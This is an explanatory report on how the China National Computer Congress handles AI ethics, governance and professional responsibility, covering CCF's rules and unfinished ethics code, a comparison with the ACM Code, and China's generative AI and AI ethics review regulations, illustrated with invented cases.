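# Forums on AI ethics, governance and professional responsibility at the China National Computer Congress

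## What CNCC is and how its forums work

The China National Computer Congress (CCNC) is the annual meeting of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society for computing in China. CCF has held it since 2003, and it now draws more than ten thousand people a year from universities, research institutes and companies. Most of the programme is technical. A smaller part covers what computing professionals owe the public, what Chinese law requires of AI service providers, and who is responsible for the actions of AI agents. These agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by using tools and operating computers instead of only producing text.

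### The federation and its congress

CCF dates from 1962. An undated CCF page about the society lists 128,000 paying members, 40 technical committees, 16 working committees and 45 chapters nationwide. These totals are approximate, since CCF's *Technical Committees* gives the number of technical committees as 38. According to the same source, they bring together specialists in a field for meetings, standards work and training. The working committees run the society's affairs. CCF's *17 Working Committees and their functions*, which lists only sixteen, includes one that handles complaints about members' academic ethics and another that organises forums on technology for public welfare. It does not include the separate ethics committee that CCF announced in 2020. The Committee on Public Policies matters most for understanding the forums because it presents CCF's comments on major policies to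 the authorities or the public.

CCF says that it runs independently, takes no government money and lets its members elect the board. This independence covers its finances and management but not its politics. CCF's *中国计算机学会章程* (2024), the charter that the members' delegates adopted in October 2023, commits the society to following state policy as well as the law, and to accepting the overall leadership of the Communist Party. Two state-linked bodies supervise CCF and must approve any change to the charter: the China Association for Science and Technology, which oversees its work, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers it. The president, the vice-presidents and the secretary-general must uphold the Party's line. The charter also commits CCF to promoting fairness, independence and innovation, and readers should probably take both this commitment and the political one seriously.

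The 2026 congress, the twenty-third, met in Chengdu from 21 to 24 October. *第二十三届中国计算机大会在成都开幕* (杨, 2026) reports more than 11,000 registrations, 17 invited talks, 3 congress forums, 167 thematic forums, nearly 40 other activities and a trade exhibition of about 15,000 square metres. Feng Dengguo, the computer scientist who chaired the congress, told reporters on 10 October that an ordinary academic conference answers the question "what did I do", while CNCC has to answer "where should we go" (计, 2026, *计算领域该往哪里走？*). That aim helps to explain why a computing conference gives plenary time to what people should study, or to who is to blame when software acts on its own.

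### How a forum comes about

CNCC uses "forum" for two kinds of event. A congress forum is a plenary panel, and there were only three in 2026. A thematic forum is a parallel session on one subject, with its own chairs and speakers.

CCF has to approve an event before anyone can plan its sessions. Under its regulations on academic events (*中国计算机学会学术活动组织条例*), the prospective organiser of a large CCF event applies in writing six months ahead. Headquarters replies within two weeks and gives an approved event a number. Exceptionally important events go to the executive council, a smaller body that acts for CCF's elected council between its meetings. CNCC's local organisers in 2026 included a Sichuan exhibition company and three universities.

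Two committees then divide the work. The programme committee, under Chen Xilin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, looks after the invited talks and the congress forums. At the press conference, covered in the technology outlet 智东西's *2026中国计算机大会定了，12位院士演讲，腾讯阿里百度、小米京东都来了* (2026), Chen said the committee concentrates on finding the right convener for each panel, because the convener's standing and knowledge of the field decide how good the panel will be. The three conveners in 2026 were Ren Kui, Huang Gang and Wen Jirong. Their panels dealt with the security of AI agents, what people should learn and do in the age of AI, and the future of the software industry once AI writes code. Chen said the guests came from the software industry, education and business as well as from research.

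The forum committee, whose chair for the academic side is Cui Peng of Tsinghua University, is responsible for thematic forums. It sets the broad themes and revises them every year. In 2026 there were eleven. Agents and robots had shared a theme the year before, but the committee separated them because both had grown so fast. Another theme is "AI safety and governance", where the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. No theme has ethics or professional responsibility in its name, so a session on either has to go under another heading.

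How an individual thematic forum gets onto the programme is harder to establish. *CNCC2026*, a collection of previews on the technology news site 雷峰网, includes an announcement by the company Yuanmu Intelligence (圆木智能) that it had jointly initiated a thematic forum on industrial agents. So a firm can help to launch a session on a subject close to its own business. The press-conference reports do not explain how the forum committee chooses among proposals or how many it rejects.

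People from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other firms chaired 25 of the 167 thematic forums, 智东西 reported, and 92 of the 789 speakers came from companies. Those speakers made up about one in nine of the total and appeared in 63 forums, more than a third. In debates about responsibility, company participants can explain which new duties would be workable, but they also have an interest in how heavy those duties are, since the duties would fall on them.

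### From tutorial to debate

In 2026 the forum committee arranged the thematic forums as a sequence. Tutorials teach the established knowledge of a field, frontier reports present recent results, and debate forums bring together scholars and business people from different fields to argue about direction. According to 计, Cui said the three types answer "what to learn", "what exists" and "where to go". All 24 tutorials took place on 21 October, the day before the opening ceremony (李 and 王, 2026, *2026中国计算机大会在成都开幕*). The 101 frontier reports and 42 debates were scheduled for the other days.

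Only a quarter of the thematic forums were debates, which would be fewer than four per theme if spread evenly across the eleven themes. A subject can therefore appear at CNCC, even prominently, without anyone debating it publicly.

CCF has a much older format for debate, the Young Computer Scientists and Engineers Forum (YOCSEF), which it created in 1998. By CCF's own later account, young members had no voice in the society at the time. YOCSEF is formally a series of events, not an organisation. According to *YOCSEF文化培训* (周, 2021), a set of training slides for its organisers, it had branches in 27 cities and held more than 200 events a year. Its most characteristic event is the "viewpoint forum", which two chairs run jointly. Speakers share 30 minutes to introduce the subject, and three hours of debate follow. The recommended size is 40 to 60 people, and the press must attend.

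Much of the training consists of prohibitions, most of them against the habits of official meetings. A viewpoint forum cannot have welcoming speeches, list a "guiding" institution on its poster, or become a panel where invited guests do most of the talking. Organisers start 45 days ahead and rehearse the argument among themselves at least twice. Reviewers check that a proposal says what its organisers really think, and says it sharply enough. Members don't have to agree or even be right, as long as the opinion is their own.

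The slides identify Cui Peng as YOCSEF's twenty-third chair and the source of its advice on running a viewpoint forum. He is apparently the same Cui Peng who chaired the CNCC forum committee in 2026. CNCC's debate forums use the same Chinese term for debate as YOCSEF, *sibian*, but they may not follow its rules. Three hours of open argument would be hard to fit into a crowded four-day programme, and neither Cui's remarks at the press conference nor the reports of the opening mention such a requirement.

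### What it means that CCF is the host

Under CCF's hosting rules, which date from 2013 and were revised in March 2020, CCF owns any event it hosts and carries the political, legal and economic responsibility for it. When CCF only assists or supports another host, it carries none of these responsibilities and requires a written statement saying so. Its technical committees and other branches may not act as host. They have no legal personality, and under the charter CCF is legally responsible for what they do. Every event must comply with national laws and regulations. Organisers who ignore CCF's regulations risk criticism, a warning or the closure of their event.

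The rules do not define "political responsibility". Given who supervises CCF, it probably means that its leaders would have to explain themselves to the Association for Science and Technology, and to the Party, if something said at an event caused trouble.

Speakers at CNCC forums give their own opinions, not CCF's. If a professor tells a panel that every agent should carry a registered identity, that is the professor's view. As host, the society undertakes to secure an attractive subject and high-quality content, which does not mean it agrees with what speakers say. CCF can take positions through its Committee on Public Policies, the decisions of its councils, and documents that its president signs as legal representative. The choice of subjects does reflect on the society, especially for the three congress forums, because a committee of the congress chose those subjects from all the ones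 it could have put before a plenary audience.

Responsibility of this kind also affects what people are likely to say on stage. In the YOCSEF slides, 周 is unusually frank about why organisers fail to come up with good subjects. They spend only two hours choosing the subjects for a whole year, and they do not dare, because of "red lines and yellow lines". Red lines are limits nobody may cross, and yellow lines are presumably those that call for caution.

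The model events in the same slides suggest what kinds of controversy a forum can take up. One was about how China's high-tech industry could survive a ban on chip supplies, and took place on the second day after the news broke. Another was about the "five onlys", the habit of judging researchers only by papers, titles and similar counts. Judging by its title, the event took the abolition of that habit for granted and was about what should replace it. Organisers may also speak up for an industry that has been treated unfairly, and the slides give the example of an affair involving IEEE, the engineers' association based in the United States. These are real controversies, and the one about research evaluation affected the careers of most people in the room. But two of them concern pressure from abroad, and the third is about how to complete a reform that is not itself in question.

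Something similar probably holds for AI at CNCC. Participants are likely to disagree about how to carry out a rule, who should bear a duty, or whether the technology to comply exists yet. They are much less likely to openly challenge the state's authority to make the rule, so the absence of such a challenge is weak evidence that they all agree with it.

### Ethics, governance and professional responsibility

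A single forum may deal with ethics, governance and professional responsibility, which are easily confused. Ethics concerns what a person or organisation ought to do, whether or not any rule requires it. Governance is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that a state, profession or company uses to steer a technology and enforce its decisions. Professional responsibility means the duties people take on when they practise an occupation that others rely on. Clients, colleagues or the public can hold them to account for those duties.

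One topic of the 2026 congress panel on agents was the risk that a company brings in AI agents on a large scale and loses control of them. Suppose an engineer is about to connect an agent to the company's payment system under an employee's login. Nobody will then be able to tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent moved the money. The ethical question is whether it is right to expose customers to losses that nobody can trace. The governance questions are which law or company rule requires the agent to have its own identity, and who checks. The questions of professional responsibility are whether the engineer must refuse to sign off, or at least warn someone, and what follows if the engineer keeps quiet.

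The answers can differ. The arrangement may be wrong even if it breaks no rule, or the company may have broken a rule even though the engineer gave a clear warning and did everything the profession could ask.

### What the surviving record can prove

The evidence for claims about what happened at CNCC varies greatly in quality. A programme shows who accepted a place or received an invitation, under what title and on what subject, but not what anyone argued or even whether a listed speaker turned up.

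Organisers' releases are useful for dates, places, prizes and totals, but they can be extremely thin. In its English news list, CCF gave the 2024 congress one sentence, which covers the year, the town of Hengdian and its nickname, the "Chinese Hollywood". Previews in the trade press are fuller but are meant to attract attendees, and several on 雷峰网 advertise early-bird tickets alongside the speaker's subject. They often set out a forum's questions, which helps show what its chairs intended, but they date from weeks before the talks.

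Press reports are mostly no better as sources on the forums. The account by 李 and 王 of the 2026 opening gives the attendance, the foreign delegations and a summary of the speech by a vice-governor of Sichuan, who hoped the congress would help local firms and universities work together. It names only some of the speakers who gave the scientific talks that followed. 杨 gives more detail on the panel on agents, listing five topics of discussion, the first being how to authenticate an agent's identity and assign responsibility, but does not attribute any opinions to individual panellists. Matching figures in several newspapers are not independent confirmation, because the reporters took them from the same press conference. The figures still vary a little, with 计 reporting more than 700 speakers for the congress and 智东西 reporting 789 for the thematic forums alone.

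Recordings, slides and transcripts of the talks are the only good evidence of what a person argued. CCF's event regulations require organisers to collect slides and video during an event and give them to the host, but organisers need the speaker's prior agreement and a signed form to share a talk. The published talks are therefore only those whose speakers approved their release, and a speaker who went further on stage than planned can easily keep the talk off the internet.

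For 2026, CCF has added a volume of forum proceedings, which it plans to publish electronically in March or April 2027. The volume should greatly improve the record of prepared contributions. It will help less with the debates, because the replies are often the most informative part and an author writing up the session has several months to reconsider them.

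## What CCF asks of computing professionals

Professional responsibility in computing comes from expertise. The people who build a system usually learn of its faults first, and most people who depend on it cannot check it themselves. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* gives the example of algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a bank loan or bail. An applicant who is turned down will rarely know whether the software worked properly. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) lists computing professionals' obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. The difficult cases tend to arise when an employer wants something that would hurt the public.

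Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty under the law, whereas a professional duty can apply where no law does. BCS, the British computing society, expects its professional rules to set a higher standard than the general law, and it can expel members who break them (BCS, 2022). Academic integrity is narrower than professional responsibility, since it concerns honesty in research and publication, and an engineer can write an honest paper about a dangerous product. CCF has had detailed rules on academic integrity for twenty years, but much less on its members' other duties.

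### The ethics committee and its missing code

In June 2020 CCF (2020) announced a Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics. CCF reasoned that a society of computing specialists should set norms of conduct and require both its members and other practitioners to follow them. The committee was to study codes of conduct in computing and write norms, which CCF would publish once its Board approved them.

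The norms were to cover both individuals and organisations, including research institutions and companies that provide products. This was the most ambitious part of the plan. If a code binds only individuals, an engineer who cites it may be arguing with a company that never agreed to it.

CCF also said the code would reflect CCF's values and be consistent with "the universal value orientation of human beings". The charter that CCF adopted three years later has a different emphasis and commits the society to core socialist values and patriotism. Selling unsafe software is probably wrong under both sets of values, but they might conflict over a system for monitoring people. Only a written code would show which set CCF puts first.

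The committee has two chairs by design, one from science and technology and one from philosophy and ethics. CCF's executive board approved both on 27 June 2020. Chen Daoxu, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, had taught for nearly forty years and represented CCF in the accreditation of Chinese engineering degrees. Wang Guoyu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, directed research centres on the ethics of medicine and technology and led a national project on ethical policy for precision medicine. The pairing makes sense for a drafting committee because Chen knew how to turn general requirements into standards universities could meet, and Wang knew the ethical literature.

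CCF could also draw on advice from abroad. The International Federation for Information Processing, which brings together national computing societies, had published suggestions on the functions and structure of such committees twelve years earlier in *Ethics of Computing Committees* (edited by Berleur, Burmeister and colleagues, 2008).

No text of the promised code can be found. CCF may have drafted one without releasing it, or the committee may have stopped work. There seems to be no public explanation, and CCF's list of working committees does not include the committee. So there is no title or date to report, and no way to tell what the code would have required of people who build AI.

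### The rules CCF does have

The closest thing CCF has to a code is its 2006 norms of academic ethics, *中国计算机学会学术道德规范*. They apply to members and to anyone who publishes with CCF or takes part in its academic activities. They forbid plagiarism, fabricating results and submitting the same paper to two places. Reviewers and prize judges must be fair and may not accept gifts of money. Authors must attend conferences to present their accepted papers.

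Under the norms, CCF publishes an offender's name and conduct on its website and in its periodicals. Plagiarists and fabricators lose their membership and cannot rejoin for two years, and CCF's conferences and journals refuse their papers for four years. A dishonest reviewer gets a warning or, at worst, loses CCF awards and honours. The executive council passed the norms for a two-year trial, after which the members' congress was supposed to adopt them formally. The copy on CCF's website still records only the trial approval, so their present status is uncertain.

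These norms do not cover AI, product safety or harm to the public. CCF's charter lists six duties of members, all owed to the society, including paying fees, recruiting new members and keeping their contact details up to date. The council or executive council can expel a member for a serious breach of the charter, but a member could release harmful software without breaching any of the six duties. CCF has a separate procedure for its fellows, who hold its highest academic honour. Its 2015 regulations on fellows set up a committee that receives complaints against them, investigates and decides on punishment.

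CCF members are also covered by a broader set of norms for scientific workers, the *科技工作者科学道德规范* (2007). It was issued by the China Association for Science and Technology, which supervises CCF, and applies to members of all the association's national societies. The norms call on members to uphold professional ethics and to see serving the people as part of their mission, and they protect the privacy and informed consent of research subjects. This comes closer to a duty to the public, although "uphold professional ethics" gives engineers little practical guidance.

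### Professional conduct on the CNCC programme

There is no record of a CNCC forum devoted to professional or academic conduct, though the surviving programmes are incomplete. The 2020 congress would have been a natural place for one, because it met four months after CCF announced the ethics committee and its theme was information technology serving social governance. *CNCC2020概要* (2020), CCF's overview from that September, lists 73 entries in the first batch of technical forums, none of which has ethics in its title.

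The forum closest to ethics is "Engineer culture in technical organisations", which Liu Fuqiang of the firm msup chaired. Jin Zhi of Peking University chaired another on quality assurance for AI software, a subject relevant to deciding when a product is fit for release. CCF planned more than 100 technical forums that year, so a later batch of forums may have included one on ethics.

The 2021 congress had a forum on speech technology and its "social mission". In its preview of the forum, CCF attributed the field's importance partly to national information security and the spread of Chinese culture. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois was to talk about providing speech technology to communities with few resources. Another talk was on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Both subjects matter to the public, but a mission of this kind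 concerns what a field should achieve and doesn't specify what a practitioner should refuse to do. Shenzhen Daily's *CNCC spotlights expediting digitalization* (2021) mentions law and ethics among the subjects of that congress, but too generally to identify a session.

Because CNCC had no dedicated forum, there are no chairs, speakers or positions to compare with the committee's plan, although speakers in technical sessions may well have raised professional duties.

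### What the two chairs have done since

Chen does not appear to have published an argument about professional ethics in computing, at least not one that is easy to find. His work on accreditation suggests an interest in what graduates should be able to do, but that is too little to infer his view of professional duty.

Wang Guoyu has been much more visible. At a forum on the ethics of technology in November 2025, she held a public dialogue with Yuan Zhenguo, an education scholar at East China Normal University, about who is responsible for work that people and AI produce together. They started from an experiment at Yuan's university, which had called for papers with an AI as lead author. Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025) reports Yuan's answers but not Wang's. One of his answers was that the experiment was meant to document how people guide AI in writing.

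Her other recent work concerns ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project before it goes ahead. Fudan has developed an AI agent system for this purpose called Yi Jian (一鉴), and its president describes it as the first in the world. The first version reviewed basic research. Version 2.0, released in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, also reviews AI projects, especially medical ones. Wang told 央视新闻 (2026), in *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿*, that it checks for traditional ethical problems as well as those AI creates. She hopes it will support ethics review in developing countries and narrow the gap between them and countries with more advanced AI.

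A tool like this could help where trained reviewers are scarce. The broadcaster's report has no figures on how often Yi Jian agrees with experienced reviewers or what it misses, so the tool's quality is hard to judge. Yi Jian also addresses a different problem from the one CCF gave the committee. Ethics review examines submitted projects, while a professional code would have to guide an engineer who discovers a fault months later with no reviewer involved.

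A code may yet come from outside CCF. On 27 November 2026 a national society for the ethics of science and technology held its founding meeting at Fudan, which also houses its secretariat. Its first president, Mei Hong, was president of CCF when it set up the ethics committee. According to *中国科技伦理学会成立* (高, 2026), the society will support work on ethical norms, standards and laws, and strengthen ethics education. Its remit covers all of science and technology, so rules for software engineers may not come soon.

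### Comparison with the ACM Code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society based in the United States, has the best-known code in the field. It announced the current version in July 2018, the first update since 1992 (ACM, 2018). The most detailed code of conduct CCF has published is its 2006 norms, which cover only academic conduct, so comparing the two is slightly unfair.

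Under the preamble to the ACM Code, computing professionals should reflect on the wider effects of their work and consistently support the public good. This applies to ordinary paid work, whereas CCF mostly speaks of the public good in connection with special projects. At its 2023 Conference on Tech for Good in Hangzhou, experts discussed how technology could bring convenience and care to more people, and its Committee on Technology for Good selects exemplary cases every year. These activities are worthwhile, but a company could win recognition for one product while releasing another that harms people.

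The two documents differ most on harm. CCF's norms do not mention it outside academic life. The ACM Code makes avoiding harm a general principle and adds a duty to report signs of risk in a system. If managers fail to act, professionals may need to report the risk to more senior people or outside the organisation, though the Code also warns that careless reporting can do damage. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) summarises the Code as asking companies and their staff to reduce the ill effects of their technology and, where they can't, to keep some products off the market. Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting, told Xconomy that company leaders and programmers should ask themselves whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that under the Code the answer is no.

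CCF is, if anything, more precise than ACM about sanctions. Its norms attach a fixed penalty to most offences, while the ACM Code treats violations as inconsistent with membership and leaves the remedy to a separate procedure. However, CCF has never published a rule that would let it punish someone for endangering the public.

### An invented case

Suppose an engineer called Lin, who belongs to both societies, works on a model that answers patients' messages for a chain of clinics. Her tests show that it fails to recognise one in five descriptions of a stroke. Her manager knows this but tells her to release the model on Monday anyway, because a competitor is about to launch and a fix can follow.

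CCF's 2006 norms would apply to Lin only if she wrote a paper about the model. They would then forbid her to falsify the test results and require her to assess her own work objectively. They have no rule about Monday's release. Under the 2007 norms for scientific workers, she could appeal to "professional ethics", but her manager could reply that meeting deadlines is also professional.

Under the ACM Code, Lin should report the risk and should not help release the model in this state. If her manager won't listen, she should go to someone more senior, and if that fails too, consider going outside the company. The Chinese version of the software engineering code that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved would also support her, because it tells engineers to serve their employer's interests only as far as the public interest allows. Chinese engineers have had this clear rule in their own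 language for years, although it does not come from CCF.

None of these documents would save Lin's job. In 2020 CCF planned norms for organisations, which might have helped more because they could have required the clinics' supplier itself to hold the release.

### Do codes without sanctions matter?

A sceptic would say that Lin's manager can ignore any code that nobody enforces. If Lin refuses, she may soon lose her job, and if she complies, no professional body is likely to find out. China already has official ethical norms of this type. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the national norms of that year specify no means of enforcement and no punishment.

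Adding sanctions would only partly solve the problem, because a professional society can punish effectively only when it controls something the offender needs. An engineer can generally write software without belonging to ACM or CCF, so expulsion does not end a career the way losing a medical licence does. CCF's four-year ban on papers seriously threatens a professor who needs publications, but it hardly threatens Lin's manager.

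Wang Shuqin, a philosopher at Capital Normal University, spoke at the 2025 forum about scientists and engineers in general. According to Fudan University, she argued that law always lags behind technology, leaving grey areas without explicit rules where people have to rely on moral self-discipline. She wants law and virtue to reinforce each other. On this view, a code is useful even before anyone is punished under it, because it helps people recognise duties that the law does not yet cover.

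This is a philosophical argument, and she gave no evidence that engineers with a code behave better. It is most convincing for someone like Lin, who already suspects the release is wrong. A code would let Lin present her refusal as the standard of her profession, which is harder to dismiss than one employee's scruples, and colleagues could back her on the same grounds. It would do much less about a manager who doesn't care. The sceptic is probably right about him, and the pressure would have to come from his company or the law.

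## What Chinese rules ask of AI providers, and how CNCC forums took them up

Chinese law puts most of that pressure on the company. The main rules for chatbots, image generators and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other state bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They rank below the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which they apply to generative AI.

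### Who has to comply

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Providers can be organisations or individuals, and include those who offer a model through a programming interface. Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt while they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures define "provider" and "user" but not "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover some borderline cases.

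Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight, and to tolerant, prudent supervision that varies with the type and level of risk. An official could cite this principle for leniency or for severity, so it can't settle a case alone. But it explains why the rules combine restrictions with articles on sharing computing power, opening public data for training and developing Chinese chips.

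### The main duties

Under the content rule, the most political one, providers and users must uphold core socialist values and may not generate material that incites subversion, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The ban also covers pornography and false information that other laws prohibit. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

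Providers must take effective measures against discrimination at every stage, from choosing training data to running the service. The listed grounds include ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health. Training data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources, and the provider needs consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If people annotate the data by hand, the provider must write clear instructions, train the annotators and check samples of their work.

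Providers have a separate duty to label generated images, video and similar content so that people can recognise it as generated. For this duty, the Measures refer to the rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes those rules as concerned with authenticity. The rules cover synthetic text, speech, music, images and virtual characters, and apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

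A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. Inspectors can ask any provider where its training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works.

In the invented case of the stroke model, Lin's employer would probably be a provider, because the clinics' patients are members of the public. The Interim Measures forbid endangering people's health, so releasing the model on Monday might break the law. The Measures also require effective steps to improve accuracy, but the company could answer that it had a fix planned. These provisions do not give Lin a right to refuse.

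### What the regulator softened

The regulator had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023. Cai Peng (2023), of the law firm Zhong Lun, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two versions side by side. The main differences are these:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content had to be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
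| Training data | Providers had to guarantee truthful, accurate, objective and diverse data | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Required before any service opened to the public | Required only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt action and a report to the authorities, but no three-month limit |
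| Users' identity | Users had to give their real identity | No such rule |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that no other law covered | No fines beyond those in other laws |

The first two changes matter most to engineers. Nobody can guarantee that a language model's output is always true, so every provider would have been in breach of the draft. A company can meet the "effective measures" standard, though it is unclear how much effort is enough.

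Some of the changes soften the rules less than they appear to. The draft based its identity rule on the Cybersecurity Law, and dropping the rule did not change that law. The authorities can still suspend a service and fine providers under other statutes. The final version also added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities, which made the rules stricter on that point.

The explicit exemption for research and internal use is also new. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), also of Han Kun, thought it greatly reduced the compliance burden while a model is under development. They credited public comments for the change but did not say whose.

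### The ethics documents around the Measures

China has three relevant national documents on ethics, which differ in legal force. The oldest is the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), from the national expert committee on AI governance. It sets six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, human control, responsibility and ethical literacy. Another 18 apply to particular activities, with five for managing AI, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use.

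These norms are non-binding guidance for individuals as well as organisations. Lin could still quote them, because one of the supply norms is that companies should not offer products that fall short of quality standards. The final chapter invites learned societies to write more specific norms, and the code that CCF had announced a year earlier would have fit that invitation.

The other two documents are binding. Ten government departments issued the trial measures on science and technology ethics review in 2023. The measures cover every field of research and set out who reviews a project and by what procedure. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) says that the core of the system is review by the institutions themselves, which bear the primary responsibility.

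The trial measures on AI ethics review, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), adapt this system to AI. Ten departments issued them on 20 March 2026 and made them public in early April. The measures have been binding since the day of issue, and violators face penalties under several laws, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline". "Trial" probably means only that the departments expect to revise them.

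These rules apply to AI research and development that may put human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development at risk. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work are responsible for reviewing it and must follow the 2023 rules on setting up an ethics committee. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, and together they must have knowledge of AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An institution without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

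Some projects need a second review by experts whom a ministry or the provincial authorities appoint. The industry ministry lists three kinds in its own explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026):

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that carry safety or health risks.

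The August 2025 draft of the 2026 measures, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's intended use, misuse and abuse. The final text mentions only the risks of the technology's expected application. This is a loss, because the worst uses of a general-purpose model are often ones its makers did not intend.

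### A laboratory opens its model

Suppose Professor Zhao's laboratory at a provincial university trains a chat model that discusses the news. The university uses it internally for a year and then offers it to everyone in China.

**Training.** The laws on personal information and copyright already apply, but the Interim Measures do not yet. The ethics review measures probably apply too, because a model that discusses the news could affect public order. As project leader, Zhao must send the university's committee a research plan, a risk assessment and a signed commitment to research ethics. The committee normally decides within 30 days of accepting the application. If it judges that the model could mobilise public opinion, the university must also apply to the province for the second review, which takes up to another 30 days.

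The university's staff now use the model to draft reports, and the Interim Measures' exemption for internal use still covers them. The exemption may not apply once 40,000 students have accounts. They belong to the institution, but an official could reasonably regard so large a group as part of the public. Zhao has to tell the committee if the ethical risks change. The committee normally checks the project at least once a year, or every six months if it went through the second review.

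Once the university opens the model to the public, it becomes a provider, with all the duties on content, discrimination, data and labelling. It must have an agreement with registered users, offer a channel for complaints and protect what people type in. Because the model discusses the news, the university will almost certainly also need a security assessment and a filing, which can determine when a model launches. Asian Legal Business reported that the first eight companies and institutions with approved filings, including Baidu and ByteDance, opened their models to the public in late August 2023.

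The training data could cause trouble at this point, because inspectors may ask where it came from and how the annotators worked. The laboratory will have collected and annotated the data in its first months, when the Interim Measures did not apply. A laboratory that might ever release a model should therefore keep records as if it were already a provider.

Nearly all these duties fall on the university. Under the ethics review measures, Zhao must personally apply for review and report changes in risk. The penalty article in those measures isn't limited to institutions, so Zhao could in principle be punished for skipping the review. A doctoral student who trains the model has no duties under either set of rules, unless the student is also the project leader. A student who independently offers the model to the public online would also have duties, because an individual who serves the public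 is a provider.

### Do the rules slow research?

The Interim Measures are unlikely to slow research much, because of the exemption. But they may discourage a university from releasing a model, which would hurt outside researchers who want to test it.

Ethics review is a more plausible source of delay because it begins before the model exists. A project on the ministry's list could wait about 60 days for the two reviews, not counting time to prepare documents or an extension in a difficult case. That might be tolerable for a team that trains one large model a year, but much worse for a small group that changes direction every few weeks.

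Under the 2026 measures, two committee members can use a simplified procedure to approve a low-risk project, or a small change that does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. The second review may also not be needed if a project is already subject to filing or approval under the rules on generative AI and those checks cover ethics. The industry ministry describes this exception as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

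There seem to be no published figures on how long reviews take in practice. A trial programme that began in May 2026 may provide better evidence. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), it starts in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones and is meant to find workable ways to carry out the reviews.

At a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, the organisation's deputy director-general raised the opposite concern, that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI, as 吴 and 程 (2026) reported in *国际论坛热议AI治理 强调应平衡创新与监管*. Both complaints can be true, because a review may delay a harmless project and still miss a risk that appears only after release.

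### What CNCC speakers said about the rules

No CNCC speaker from 2020 to 2025 is on record as taking either side of this disagreement, and there is no identifiable forum from those years on AI regulation, the governance of generative AI or the safety of large models. The record is too incomplete to rule one out. CNCC2023 alone had 130 technical forums, and one of them may well have dealt with the new rules.

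Three kinds of evidence can link a forum to a policy document. The strongest is a speaker citing the document. The presence of an official or drafter on the panel shows that the forum had contact with policymakers, but not what they exchanged. A shared subject is the weakest evidence, because many AI sessions at any congress cover a subject that some regulation also covers.

CNCC2023, whose theme was digital infrastructure, met in Shenyang from 26 to 28 October 2023, ten weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The closest known contribution was an invited talk, not a forum. According to the abstract in CCF's *斯坦福大学James Landay教授作特邀报告,先睹为快* (2023), James Landay of Stanford University planned to argue that "AI for good" is not good enough, and that recognising AI's effects on society does not make a project human-centred. In his view, developers should test designs with users, involve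 the affected communities from the early stages and forecast effects on society throughout the project. He also thought they need colleagues from design, the social sciences, and fields such as medicine or law.

The abstract cites no Chinese rule, so its only connection to the rules is a shared subject. Landay's proposal does reveal a limit of the Interim Measures, which apply to a developer only when the public can use the product. The 2026 ethics review starts earlier and includes specialists in ethics and law, as he would want, but it does not require anyone to consult the affected communities. The resemblance is not evidence that the drafters knew of his talk.

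CNCC2024 in Hengdian included a forum on the exploration and application of large models. AntTech's *AI Large Model Technology Exploration and Application Forum (CNCC2024)* (2024) is an advance notice from the technology account of Ant Group, a financial technology company. It announced speakers from Ant, universities and research institutes on knowledge enhancement, data infrastructure, diffusion models and medical models, among other topics. Medical models raise questions of safety, but the announced programme was technical. The link to the Interim Measures is again a shared subject, and it is weak.

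There is even less to report from CNCC2020 and CNCC2021, because both took place before China had rules specifically for generative AI. No relevant session has been identified for 2022 or 2025.

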